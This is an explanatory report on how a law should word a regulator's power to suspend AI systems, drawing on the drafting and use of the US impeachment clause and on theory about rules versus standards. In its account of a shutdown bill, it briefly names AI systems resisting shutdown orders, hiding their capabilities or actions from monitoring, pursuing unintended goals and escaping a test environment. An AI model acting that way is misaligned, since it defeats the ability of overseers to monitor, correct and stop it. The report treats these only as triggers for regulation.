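# Suspending AI systems: a general ground such as "serious abuse of trust" or a list of specific violations?

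## What is a power to suspend an AI system, and what is the choice about its wording?

A power to suspend an AI system is a regulator's legal authority to order a company to temporarily stop offering or using the system. Where the law requires AI developers to hold a licence, a regulator can have a similar power to suspend the licence, which stops the developer from doing what the licence allows, such as releasing new models. Permanently withdrawing a licence or approval is called revocation.

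A law that creates such a power has to state when the regulator may use it. Its drafters can choose a general ground, written in broad evaluative words that someone applies case by case. The US Constitution does this for removal from office with "high Crimes and Misdemeanors". Or they can write a closed list of events and violations, any one of which permits suspension. Under either wording, the regulator may fail to suspend a system that it should have suspended (a missed suspension) or suspend one that it should have left alone (a wrongful suspension). The choice is difficult for AI systems because serious misconduct in the field is often new, so drafters may not foresee it and include it in a list.

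### The parts of a suspension power

A suspension power has several parts, and the ground for suspension is one of them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, has most of the others. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

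The *trigger* is the condition that must hold before the regulator may act. In this bill it is a "covered incident", which means one of four things: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage; the system hiding its capabilities, intentions or past actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

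The *standard of proof* is how sure the regulator has to be. Here the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, but the bill doesn't state how certain the Secretary must be. Fear of a future incident would not be enough. The *decision-maker* is the Secretary, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The *scope* of an order can range from cutting off a single account to shutting down the whole system, and the action must be proportionate to the incident. The bill sets no limit on an order's *duration*. To seek *review*, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and five days without an answer count as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

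This report is about the trigger. The other parts of the power, such as scope, duration and review, matter here only as far as they can make up for a trigger's faults. They can do a good deal to limit the harm from wrongful suspensions. For example, a loosely worded trigger is less worrying if an order lapses after two weeks or a court can lift it within days. They help much less when a system should be suspended but no trigger covers the case, because they apply only once the regulator has grounds to suspend.

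### Rules and standards

Legal theorists treat the choice of wording as one between rules and standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses speeding laws as an example. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because one "triggering fact", the car's speed, settles whether the driver broke the law. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard, because someone has to consider the road, the weather and the traffic, and then judge. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to write and standards more to apply.

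Montana applied the standard on its highways. Its law required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", and listed factors such as traffic, brakes and the width of the road without weighting them. One Sunday morning in 1996, a patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at a steady 85 miles per hour on a dry, almost empty road. The patrolman considered that speed unreasonable but offered no opinion on what a reasonable one would have been. The state's Attorney General could not name one either, and told the judges that it would depend on the conditions and on the officer's discretion. About 190 officers were on the road, each using their own judgment. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision as too vague to support a criminal conviction. By the following year the top speed on Montana's interstates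 was 75 miles per hour, day and night, Deseret News reported.

The court still left some general standards in place, though. It pointed out that the state could prosecute people who endangered others under its laws on reckless and careless driving, and both words are evaluative too. Stanko was also a criminal case, and a suspension order is not a criminal conviction, so the ruling alone does not rule out a general ground for suspending AI systems.

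Korobkin treats rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum, and laws can move along it. A speed limit becomes more like a standard if judges keep excusing drivers from it. A standard can also become more like a rule. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court finds that an apartment without heating is not habitable. If later courts treat that decision as binding, lack of heating becomes a triggering fact, and the standard now contains a small rule. "Serious abuse of trust" could become more like a rule in the same way, but only if regulators suspend AI systems often enough, and explain their decisions well enough, to build up precedents.

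### Open texture

Drafters can't easily remove the need for judgment by making each item on a list precise. The best-known example comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is doubtful whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy automobiles. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Schauer (2008) observes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that we can anticipate these doubts when we write the rule. A careful drafter can therefore add a line about bicycles.

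Hart drew on a harder problem, which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described in 1945 and named open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say roughly that a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the thing settles whether the word applies. In one of Waismann's examples, an animal in the next room looks and purrs like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Nobody has ever had to decide whether such an animal is still a cat. In another, a metal passes every chemical test for gold but also emits a new kind of radiation.

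Open texture is easy to confuse with some other properties of words:

- **Vagueness.** A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, by the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. "Tall" is vague, and we can cure it by agreeing on a height. Waismann held that more accurate rules remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the gap will appear.
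- **Ambiguity.** An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings. The "release" of a model can mean opening it to customers or publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. A definition fixes this.
- **Generality.** A general term covers many things, and may do so quite clearly. "Any false statement to the regulator" is very general and not especially vague.

The article *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* disputes part of this picture, particularly Waismann's view of open texture as the possibility of vagueness. Another objection is that nature fixes the boundaries of some words, so science will eventually settle whether a strange metal is gold. Shapiro and Roberts leave that question undecided, but they find open texture intuitively plausible for words that name human artefacts, such as "car" and "house". The terms an AI law relies on, such as "system", "deployment"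 and "incident", are of this kind.

They also explain that gaps tend to open when a word presupposes something about how the world normally works and that presupposition fails. "Mother" was clear enough while the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Reproductive medicine made it possible for them to be two different women, and the word's existing meaning did not settle which was the real mother.

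The covered incidents in the U.S. House of Representatives bill show how this can happen to a listed trigger. They count only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment. The exclusion seems sensible, since tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour safely, but it assumes that the test stays contained. If a system under evaluation got out and damaged another company's computers, lawyers could disagree about whether the incident happened during structured testing or whether the testing ended when the system escaped. Other words in the bill are unclear from the start. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario refers to critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", and someone will have to decide which contexts qualify. Even the figure of ten deaths depends on whether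 the system's conduct "causes" them, which is hard to say if a person acted on its advice.

Sometimes the words of a rule are clear and the result is still bad. Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, raised this possibility in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). Suppose that some citizens want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park, as a memorial. Or suppose that a law forbids sleeping in railway stations, and an officer arrests a passenger who has nodded off at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. Schauer thinks the station is the better example because the passenger is undeniably asleep, so the bad result comes from the law rather than from any unclear language. He does not accept that judges must therefore always be free to make an exception. A legal system may choose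 to tolerate some bad results in order to stop officials from rewriting its rules. In *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), Schauer rejects the claim that law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of its language.

The law can easily solve part of this problem by providing that the regulator *may* suspend an AI system when a trigger applies. The regulator can then decline to suspend in a harmless case like the sleeping passenger's. But it still can't suspend a system for something terrible that the list leaves out.

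### Fault grounds and hazard grounds

The wording also depends on whether the trigger is fault or hazard. A fault ground requires wrongdoing by the developer, such as deceiving the regulator, while a hazard ground requires only that the system be dangerous. The House bill's grounds are almost all hazard grounds. An order depends on what the system did, and the Secretary considers the company's culpability only when deciding the size of a fine.

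"Abuse of trust" is a ground based on fault, because it requires someone to have misused trust placed in them. It fits a developer that hides bad test results from a regulator who relies on them, but it describes a dangerous product poorly. Suppose the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) runs every test the law requires and reports the results honestly. A month after release, users discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The case for suspending the model is strong, but the developer hasn't abused anyone's trust. A regulator that could act only on that ground would have to leave the model running or accuse an honest company of misconduct.

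Fault grounds fit licences best, because a licence depends on confidence in the company that holds it. Hazard grounds fit orders against a single system. The match is only approximate, since a fault can also cast doubt on a system's safety. If a developer forged its safety tests, the regulator no longer has any reason to think the system is safe, and may want to suspend the system as well as the licence.

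### Two specimen clauses

From here on, this report uses two invented clauses, one for each wording. Both apply to systems and licences, and they differ only in what triggers a suspension.

**Clause A.** The regulator may suspend an AI system or a developer's licence if the developer has committed a serious abuse of trust.

**Clause B.** The regulator may suspend an AI system or a developer's licence if:

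1. the developer made a false statement to the regulator;
2. the developer did not report a serious incident;
3. the developer deployed a system without a required evaluation;
4. the developer did not carry out a fix that the regulator had ordered; or
5. the system caused harm above a stated amount.

Clause A is a standard, but it has some definite content. Schauer notes that some legal language, such as a duty to drive reasonably, may have no clear cases at all. "Serious abuse of trust" seems clearer than that, because hardly anyone would deny that forging a safety test qualifies. The word "serious" also requires the abuse to be bad enough to justify suspension.

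Clause B has such a threshold only in its second and fifth items. Read literally, the first item would let the regulator suspend a licence over a wrong office address. The first four items are fault grounds. The fifth is a hazard ground, but it applies only after the harm has happened, so Clause B does not cover the model that can teach an amateur to make a pathogen until enough people are hurt. The list also has open texture. "Deployed" is clear when a company sells access to the public, but much less clear when it gives a new model to its own engineers or runs thousands of copies internally with no outside customer. A drafter could add a residual clause, which is general wording at the end that covers what the list does not name. Clause B has none, so the regulator must fit each case under one of the five items.

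## Why did the US Framers leave the ground for removal undefined?

The Framers, the delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787, agreed that presidents, vice presidents and other civil officers would lose their posts on "Impeachment for, and Conviction of, Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". Impeachment is a formal accusation by the House of Representatives. The Senate then tries the case and can convict only if two-thirds of the senators present agree.

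The impeachment clause is only partly a general ground, since it names two offences, treason and bribery, before adding "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". The Framers defined treason elsewhere in the Constitution, as making war on the United States or helping its enemies, but they never defined "high Crimes and Misdemeanors". They seem to have added the phrase because a list of two crimes would miss serious misconduct. The records of the Convention give little support to the common explanation that they left it open to keep Congress from removing people for minor reasons. Madison, at least, thought that vague wording would make such removals easier.

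### From "malpractice" to "treason or bribery"

The Convention met behind closed doors. Its secretary, William Jackson, kept an official journal of motions and votes, and James Madison, a delegate from Virginia, took notes on the speeches. Farrand, in *The Records of the Federal Convention of 1787*, printed the two together. The ground for removal went through five versions that year:

| Date | Ground for removal | Who proposed it |
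|---|---|---|
| June 2 | malpractice or neglect of duty | Hugh Williamson and William Davie |
| August 6 | treason, bribery or corruption | Committee of Detail |
| September 4 | treason or bribery | Committee of Eleven |
| September 8 | treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanors against the United States | George Mason, as amended |
| September 12 | treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanors | Committee of Style |

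The June wording, in the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*, was a standard broad enough to cover carelessness as well as crime. George Mason of Virginia wanted some way to remove an unfit executive because he thought that the people choosing the executive could make a mistake, and that whoever they chose could become corrupt (Howarth, 2016, *A consideration of Presidential 'removal'*).

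According to *James Madison's Notes of the Constitutional Convention (July 20, 1787)*, the delegates argued at length about the power to impeach the president. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania wanted to delete it. Pinckney feared that the legislature would hold impeachment "as a rod over the Executive". Morris thought that re-election would be proof enough of a president's innocence. He then conceded that corruption and a few other offences should be impeachable, but he wanted a closed list, saying that the cases "ought to be enumerated & defined".

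Madison's own speech that day suggested a much wider ground for removal. He wanted protection against the "incapacity, negligence or perfidy" of the chief magistrate, who might lose his abilities after taking office, steal public money, oppress people or betray his trust to a foreign power. Under the previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation, Congress had held all executive authority, and Journal of the American Revolution's *Impeachment* (2019) recounts that the room fell silent when James Wilson proposed giving it to a single person. Madison thought a single executive posed a greater danger because most members of an assembly were unlikely to become corrupt or incapable at once, but one man easily could.

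Benjamin Franklin argued that impeachment would be good for the executive too. He said that people had assassinated rulers they could not legally remove, which denied those rulers the chance to clear their names. By the end of the debate Morris had come to support impeachment. He pointed out that Charles II of England had taken money from Louis XIV of France, though he might have seemed too secure to bribe. The states voted eight to two to keep the impeachment power.

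Nobody seems to have taken up Morris's request for a list that day, but the committees that redrafted the text moved towards one. The Committee of Detail replaced "malpractice or neglect of duty" with treason, bribery or corruption. A month later the Committee of Eleven dropped "corruption", apparently without explanation, according to Law & Liberty's *The Original Meaning of "High Crimes and Misdemeanors," Part II*. Its report, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Tuesday, September 4*, left only treason and bribery, so within three months a closed list had replaced the broad standard.

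### What Mason thought the list would miss

When this list came up on September 8, Mason asked why it stopped at treason and bribery. Treason as the Constitution defined it, he said, "will not reach many great and dangerous offences". He gave the example of Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the British. Throckmorton (2017) notes in *The 1787 Constitutional Convention* that the charges against Hastings in 1786 involved many crimes other than treason. They were largely about the oppressive use of power.

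Mason also worried about attempts to subvert the Constitution. A president might try to govern without Congress, for instance, without committing treason, which was limited to waging war against the United States or helping its enemies. Treason was defined narrowly to protect people on trial for a crime. That definition worked badly as a trigger for removal, which depended on whether someone could safely stay in office. The drafters of an AI law could make the same mistake if they borrowed their triggers for suspension from criminal offences.

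Mason's last argument concerned bills of attainder, acts by which a legislature declares a person guilty and imposes a punishment. He believed that such acts had saved the British constitution, but the new American one prohibited them. Congress would therefore have no emergency power to deal with an offender whom the list did not cover, so Mason concluded that impeachment had to reach further.

George Mason moved to add "or maladministration", meaning bad government, to the grounds for removal, and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts seconded him. Madison objected that so vague a term would amount to "a tenure during pleasure of the Senate", meaning that presidents would keep their jobs only as long as senators were happy with them. Morris was less worried, because he thought that nobody would enforce the provision and that elections every four years would prevent maladministration anyway. Mason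 then withdrew the word and proposed "other high crimes & misdemeanors" against the State.

This passed by eight states to three in Madison's count, but by seven to four in the official journal, because Jackson put South Carolina among the noes. The delegates changed "State" to "United States" to avoid ambiguity and approved the whole clause by ten to one. The Committee of Style later removed the words "against the United States".

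Neither record contains any discussion of what the new phrase meant. Howarth (2016), in *Widening the Impeachment Clause*, suggests that the delegates already understood it and saw no need to debate it. That is plausible, but we have no record of anyone deciding to leave the phrase undefined or giving a reason for doing so.

### Was the new phrase any narrower?

Mason's substitute, "high crimes and misdemeanors," came from England, where the House of Commons brought impeachments and the House of Lords decided them. The Law & Liberty essay traces the phrase's use against senior officials of the Crown back about four hundred years. Hastings faced impeachment under it. English impeachment did not extend to the monarch, so the Framers did something new by applying it to the head of the executive.

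The essay argues that this history made the phrase somewhat more precise than "maladministration". It implied that the officer had done something wrong, so an ordinary disagreement about policy would not be enough. But the difference may have been small. Many of the Framers had read William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, which treated maladministration by high officers as a "high misdemeanor". On that reading, Mason's new phrase still covered maladministration, the term he had just withdrawn. The essay therefore considers it a slight overstatement to say that the Convention rejected maladministration as a ground.

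The word "high" may have meant that an offense had to be serious, but Howarth cites Edward Christian, who edited Blackstone in 1793 and wrote that "high crimes" had "no definite signification" in impeachments and only made the charge more solemn. Christian wrote this six years after the Convention, so it is weak evidence of what the delegates thought. It shows, though, that an English lawyer of the period could know the phrase well and find no fixed test in it. The National Park Service's *Impeachments and Final Form* calls the phrase vague.

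Madison's speech immediately after the vote is the best evidence that he did not consider the problem solved. He objected to letting the Senate try a president "for any act which might be called a misdemeanor". He wanted the Supreme Court to hold the trial, or at least to form part of the tribunal. Pinckney also objected to the Senate, because the two houses could combine to remove a president who opposed a favourite law. Hugh Williamson worried instead that senators would be too lenient, because they shared so much business with the president. Morris trusted senators under oath not to convict falsely. The states rejected Madison's proposal by nine to two.

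The Framers left the ground undefined to cover serious misconduct other than treason and bribery. The common explanation is right that some delegates worried about removal for minor reasons, but they did not expect leaving the ground undefined to prevent it. For that, they relied on a familiar phrase that suggested serious wrongdoing, and on an oath and a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The breadth of Clause A, the specimen clause that allows suspension for "a serious abuse of trust", can't be expected to restrain the regulator. Any restraint would have to come from the word "serious" and from the decision procedure. "Serious abuse of trust" also has no history in AI regulation comparable to the centuries of use behind the phrase Mason borrowed.

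### Hamilton and the abuse of trust

The phrase about abuse of public trust comes from the debate over whether to ratify the Constitution. In *The Federalist 65* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the document, the New York delegate Alexander Hamilton described impeachable offences as those arising from the misconduct of public men, or "the abuse or violation of some public trust". Madison and Morris had already spoken at the Convention on July 20 of an executive who might betray his trust. But Hamilton was mainly defending the choice of the Senate as the court, and he did not quote the words "high crimes and misdemeanors" in the essay. He was describing impeachment in his own words, and the Convention had not adopted them as a test.

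Hamilton wrote that an impeachment "can never be tied down by such strict rules" as limit the discretion of courts in ordinary cases, either when prosecutors describe the offence or when judges interpret it. He accepted that this discretion was dangerous, because impeachments would divide the country into parties, and the strength of those parties might matter more than guilt or innocence.

Hamilton's solution was to make the court large, because he thought the power to ruin the most distinguished people in the country was too great to give to a small number of judges. That counts against copying the Framers' wording without their procedure. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, for example, leaves the decision to a single Secretary. If Congress replaced that bill's list with "serious abuse of trust", one official would have the kind of discretion that Hamilton wanted to spread across the whole Senate.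 But a regulator may need to act within hours, before a large body could meet, so some of the protection would have to come from quick review afterwards.

Hamilton also kept removal separate from punishment. An officer who lost his post could still be prosecuted in the ordinary courts, before different judges and a jury. The Framers therefore used a loose ground to decide who could hold a position of trust and left criminal penalties to stricter law. A developer's licence is also a position of trust in some respects, so this reasoning supports a general ground for taking away licences more than for imposing fines or prison sentences. But losing a licence could still ruin a company, just as Hamilton thought removal could ruin a politician.

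### Can we trust Madison's account?

The account of September 8 depends heavily on Madison's notes. The legal historian Mary Sarah Bilder, who spent years studying the manuscript, argues in *Madison's Notes Don't Mean What Everyone Says They Mean* (2019) that the sheet recording this conversation is not a reliable source, and she dates it to the 1790s.

During most of the summer, Madison took rough notes and wrote them up about twice a week. Bilder believes he stopped writing them up after August 21, when he was busy with committees and then fell ill, and did the rest in 1789 and 1790. By then he had spent two years listening to arguments about what the Constitution meant. He referred to himself as "M." in the sections he wrote in 1787 and as "Madison" in the later ones.

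The September 8 sheet is unusual even among the later ones. Its text stops in the middle of the last page, where Madison seems to have been fitting it to a sheet that already existed, and its watermark appears nowhere else in the manuscript. When Thomas Jefferson's nephew, John Eppes, copied the notes in the early 1790s, he remarked that part of a day's debate was missing. Bilder theorizes that Madison had removed the original while reworking a discussion of treaties, then wrote a new sheet to fill the gap. She argues that we can't tell whether he copied an earlier version or relied on memory, in which case he may have given more weight to his own objection. She does not claim that he invented the conversation.

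Some evidence also supports Madison's account. Hazzard (2019), in *22 Aug to 17 Sept*, agrees that the late notes look like later compositions or replacements, but notes that Madison can't have copied the entries for September 15 and 17 from the official journal, because Jackson kept no record on those days. Madison must have had another source, presumably his own rough notes. The journal's omission of "maladministration" proves little, since Mason withdrew the word before a vote. Rakove (2026), in *The Invention of American Constitutionalism*, accepts that Bilder has raised questions about the notes' accuracy but still calls them "the essential document" for understanding the Convention's politics.

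Madison's objection seems slightly inconsistent with his July speech, in which he had wanted protection against a negligent president, but he may have had a good reason to change his position. Earlier drafts had given impeachment trials to judges, and by September the Senate was to hold them. A broad ground was riskier with politicians deciding the case, and his recorded objection was specifically that the president would serve at the pleasure of the Senate.

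If Bilder is right, we can be less sure of Mason's reasons, of Madison's complaint about vagueness, and that the delegates considered "maladministration" at all. But the official journal independently confirms that on September 8 the Convention added "other high crimes and misdemeanors" to a list of two offences. The doubt also doesn't extend to Madison's notes on the July debate, which he wrote up that summer, or to Hamilton's essay. Together, these sources are enough to show that the Convention deliberately widened a short list, though not why. The common explanation would be weakened at least as much, because Madison's objection is also the best-known evidence that the delegates worried about removal for minor reasons when they chose the wording.

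The dispute matters less to some readers. The Law & Liberty essay *Does Inaccuracy in Madison's Notes Matter?* argues that the drafters' words deserve no more authority than what equally well-informed people published at the time. Bilder thinks two centuries of impeachment practice are a better guide than any exact words from 1787.

### Suspension before trial

The Framers had to decide whether the accused should stay in office during an impeachment trial. According to Madison's notes, Morris argued on July 20 that "the mischief will go on" if impeachment does not suspend the president's functions. But he said suspension would make impeachment nearly the same as removal, and the president would depend on whoever could impeach him.

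On September 14 Morris and John Rutledge of South Carolina moved that impeached persons "be suspended from their office until they be tried and acquitted". Madison replied that the president already depended too much on the legislature. The trial at least required both houses, but suspension would let the House alone remove him temporarily at any moment, just to make way for someone "more favorable to their views". Rufus King of Massachusetts agreed, and the motion failed by three states to eight.

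This speech is also in the part of the notes that Madison probably wrote up later, but the vote has better support. The official journal's tallies for that day, as Farrand prints them, include an unlabeled one in which Connecticut, South Carolina and Georgia voted aye and the other eight states voted no. Madison gives the same division for the suspension motion.

Mason remained unhappy with the result. At Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, he complained that a president on trial for treason would still command the army and could surround the Senate with 30,000 troops. Later that day, while defending the president's power to pardon, Madison told the delegates that if the House of Representatives suspected a president of sheltering criminals, it could "suspend him when suspected". Teaching American History's *Virginia Ratifying Convention June 18, 1788* records both remarks. The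 Constitution did not give the House that power, and Madison had argued against it nine months earlier. Perhaps he misspoke or was trying to win votes for ratification.

The Framers' clause is therefore a precedent for revocation more than for suspension. They allowed permanent removal on an open-ended ground, but only after a trial, and refused to let an accusation on the same ground suspend anyone. Their reasons apply only partly to AI. A regulator can't normally replace a suspended company with a friendlier one, and no voters chose the company. A dangerous system might also do great harm during a hearing, which strengthens the case for acting early. But Morris's worry about suspension becoming removal applies well to an order with no time limit. If a suspension lasts until competitors have replaced the model, its developer may be no better off than after a revocation.

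The Constitution did provide for temporary replacement in one situation, when the president was incapacitated. Madison and Morris had both treated incapacity as a reason for removal in July, but a president who falls gravely ill has committed no crime or misdemeanor. The Committee of Eleven dealt with incapacity separately in its report of September 4. If a president was unable to discharge the "powers or duties of his office", the vice president would exercise them until the inability ended. In the terms used for AI systems, this was a hazard ground. But the committee did not define inability either, or name anyone to decide when it had begun.

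## Has an undefined ground kept removal for serious cases?

In the United States, an undefined ground has mostly kept removal for serious cases. Despite James Madison's fears about vague wording, the Senate has removed only eight people, all of them judges, and most had done something plainly serious. The wording is probably only part of the reason. In five other cases, a majority of senators voted to convict, and the official was acquitted only because conviction requires two-thirds.

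### The American record

The House can impeach by a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Impeachment and the Constitution* (2023). By November 2026 it had impeached 21 people: fifteen judges, three presidents, two cabinet secretaries and a senator. It impeached Donald Trump twice, which makes 22 cases. Eight ended in removal and three in resignation, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans have been impeached?* The Senate acquitted in nine of the others and dismissed two.

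| Year of removal | Judge | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | John Pickering | drunkenness on the bench and unlawful rulings |
| 1862 | West Humphreys | abandoning his court and supporting the Confederacy |
| 1913 | Robert Archbald | business deals with companies that had cases in his court |
| 1936 | Halsted Ritter | bringing his court into disrepute |
| 1986 | Harry Claiborne | falsifying his tax returns |
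| 1989 | Alcee Hastings | conspiring to obtain a bribe and lying about it under oath |
| 1989 | Walter Nixon | lying to a grand jury |
| 2010 | Thomas Porteous | corrupt dealings with lawyers and false statements |

In 1787 George Mason criticised a list limited to treason and bribery. That list would probably have missed five of these eight: Pickering, Archbald, Ritter, Claiborne and Nixon. Claiborne and Nixon both refused to resign after criminal convictions and kept drawing their salaries in prison. Mason was therefore right that a short list would leave unfit people in office.

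Ritter's case shows how much a general ground can add to specific charges. The House charged him in six articles with particular offences, such as taking money from a former law partner and evading tax. A seventh article drew on the same conduct and charged that he had brought his court into "scandal and disrepute". The Senate acquitted him on all six specific articles, one of them by a single vote, and then convicted him on the seventh by 56 to 28, exactly two-thirds. One senator objected that unproven charges could not add up to a proven one, but the chair overruled him. The result is defensible, since several doubtful transactions may together show that a judge is unfit, but the general ground also let the prosecutors win without proving any of the specific charges.

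The nearest American precedent for "serious abuse of trust" is the impeachment of Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security. In February 2024 the House voted 214 to 213 to impeach him for refusing to comply with immigration law and for "breach of public trust". His opponents were mainly angry about how he had managed the border. The Senate dismissed both articles that April because it found that neither described a high crime or misdemeanor. The senators divided almost entirely by party, so although that wording appears to have prevented his removal, a Senate with a different majority might have read it the other way.

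The House has declined to act in other cases. In November 2026 it blocked eight articles of impeachment that Representative Thomas Massie had introduced against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, mainly over the war in Iran.

### Pickering, Chase and Johnson

John Pickering, a federal judge in New Hampshire, appeared in court drunk and raving, and returned a seized ship to its owner without hearing the government's witnesses. His son told the Senate that he was insane. If so, he was unfit to be a judge but had hardly committed a crime. The Judiciary Act of 1801 had offered a better solution by letting another judge take over from one who could not do the work, and a colleague had sat in Pickering's place. Congress repealed the act in 1802 as part of a wider fight over the courts.

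Impeachment was then the only way to remove Pickering. In March 1804 the senators voted on whether he was "guilty as charged", so they did not have to decide whether his conduct was a high crime or misdemeanor. They convicted him by 19 to 7, along party lines. To remove a judge who was too ill to do his job, the Senate had to treat him as an offender. A regulator that can suspend an AI system only for "serious abuse of trust" could be tempted to treat an honest developer the same way when its model turns out to be dangerous.

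On the day the Senate convicted Pickering, the House impeached Samuel Chase, a Supreme Court justice. Chase, a Federalist, had treated defendants harshly in political trials and attacked President Jefferson's party, the Republicans, while addressing a grand jury. His lawyers argued that he could be removed only for a crime that a court could try. But John Quincy Adams recorded Senator William Branch Giles, a Republican, as saying that impeachment was merely an inquiry into whether someone else could fill the office better.

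The Republicans held 25 of the 34 seats and needed 23 votes to convict. On their best charge, the speech to the grand jury, they got 19, because six of their own senators voted to acquit. Chase survived because of the two-thirds rule and because a few of his opponents voted independently. His acquittal in 1805 helped establish that Congress should not remove judges for their political opinions. Senators had given the clause a firmer meaning in practice since Pickering's trial a year earlier, although its wording had not changed.

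A specific rule made it easier to impeach President Andrew Johnson, who fought Congress over how to treat the defeated South after the Civil War. In December 1867 the House voted 108 to 57 against impeaching him on broad charges of misusing his powers, and critics of the attempt complained that he had broken no particular law. But Congress had already passed the Tenure of Office Act, which restricted the president's power to dismiss officials without the Senate's consent and made violations "high misdemeanors". When Johnson dismissed his Secretary of War, Edwin Stanton, in February 1868, the House impeached him within three days.

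The new rule was precise but still open to dispute. It protected cabinet members during the term of the president who had appointed them, and Johnson's lawyers argued that it did not cover Stanton because Abraham Lincoln had appointed him. The Senate voted 35 to 19 to convict, one vote short of the required two-thirds. Seven Republicans voted to acquit. Some of them doubted the legal case, and some disliked the senator who would have become president. The Supreme Court later concluded that the act was unconstitutional. Legislators who want to remove someone can write a rule to fit that person, so a list of specific violations does not by itself prevent abuse.

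### How much of the restraint came from procedure?

As a rough test, suppose a simple majority of senators had been enough to convict and everyone had voted the same way. The Senate would have convicted thirteen people instead of eight, adding Chase, Johnson, Secretary of War William Belknap in 1876, Judge Harold Louderback in 1933 and Trump in 2021. The ground is the same in both counts, so the difference is entirely due to the two-thirds rule. However, senators might have voted more cautiously if their votes had been certain to remove someone, and some of those who acquitted Belknap and Trump thought the Senate could not try a person who had already left office.

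The separation of accuser and judge also mattered. The House has to persuade the Senate, whose members take a special oath for the trial. The oath's effect is hard to measure. Votes from members of the accusing party prevented the conviction of Chase and Johnson, but party loyalty has often been strong since. No Democrat voted to convict Bill Clinton in 1999, and only one Republican voted to convict Trump in 2020.

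The same procedure makes it hard to remove officials who deserve it. No president has been convicted and removed, although Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 when he expected to be. People who think the Senate should have convicted Johnson or Trump will see the two-thirds rule as a cause of missed removals rather than as protection against wrongful ones.

Courts provide almost no further check on the Senate. Walter Nixon, the judge in the table and no relation to the president, was convicted by the full Senate after a committee of twelve senators heard the evidence. He argued that the Constitution's word "try" required all the senators to hear it. In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts could not decide the question, because the Constitution gives the Senate the "sole" power to try impeachments and the word "try" is too imprecise for a court to enforce. Justice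 David Souter agreed with the result but thought a court might step in if the Senate convicted someone on a coin toss.

A single regulator usually has few of the safeguards of impeachment. Its staff investigate a company, and its head both decides what the ground means and signs the order. Nobody else has to agree, whereas removing a president takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Suspending a company may also cause less political backlash, because voters notice it far less than the removal of a president. A company can normally challenge the regulator's order in court, unlike a Senate conviction. But a court can correct a wrongful suspension only if the ground is definite enough for judges to say when the regulator has misapplied it.

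Peru gives some idea of what happens when a vague ground is combined with a weaker procedure. Its constitution lets Congress remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", and Congress removed three presidents on that ground between 2020 and 2025. Removal required the votes of two-thirds of the members, but until 2026 Congress had a single chamber, which both accused and judged. In October 2025 it removed Dina Boluarte, who was deeply unpopular during a wave of violent crime, within hours of taking up the motions against her. Some of these presidents may well have deserved removal, since one had just tried to dissolve Congress and a court later convicted another of taking bribes. Still, the two-thirds rule gave little protection to a president without allies when no separate body had to judge the charge.

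Ginsburg, Huq and Landau (2021), in *The Comparative Constitutional Law of Presidential Impeachment*, argue from cases around the world that impeachment often serves to end a political crisis, not only to punish one bad actor. If they are right, the legal ground explains even less about which presidents are removed. Presidents facing similar accusations tend to fall if they have lost the support of the public and the legislature, and survive if they haven't. A regulator doesn't need to wait for such a crisis before suspending a company.

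### How South Korea added a gravity threshold

South Korea's constitution allows impeachment when an official has violated the constitution or another law while performing official duties, a ground that is both wide and fairly definite. Two-thirds of the National Assembly must vote to impeach a president. The Constitutional Court then decides the case, and six of its nine justices must agree to a removal. Unlike the US Constitution, South Korea's suspends the official from the moment of impeachment until the court rules.

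The ground does not require a violation to be serious. Read literally, it would let a president lose office over any breach of the law, however trivial. The court addressed this in 2004, after the Assembly impeached President Roh Moo-hyun. It found that he had broken the law by publicly favouring a party before an election and had acted unconstitutionally by proposing a referendum on his own presidency. But it held that removal required a violation grave enough to outweigh the harm of undoing a national election. Roh's violations did not meet that standard, so he returned to work after 63 days.

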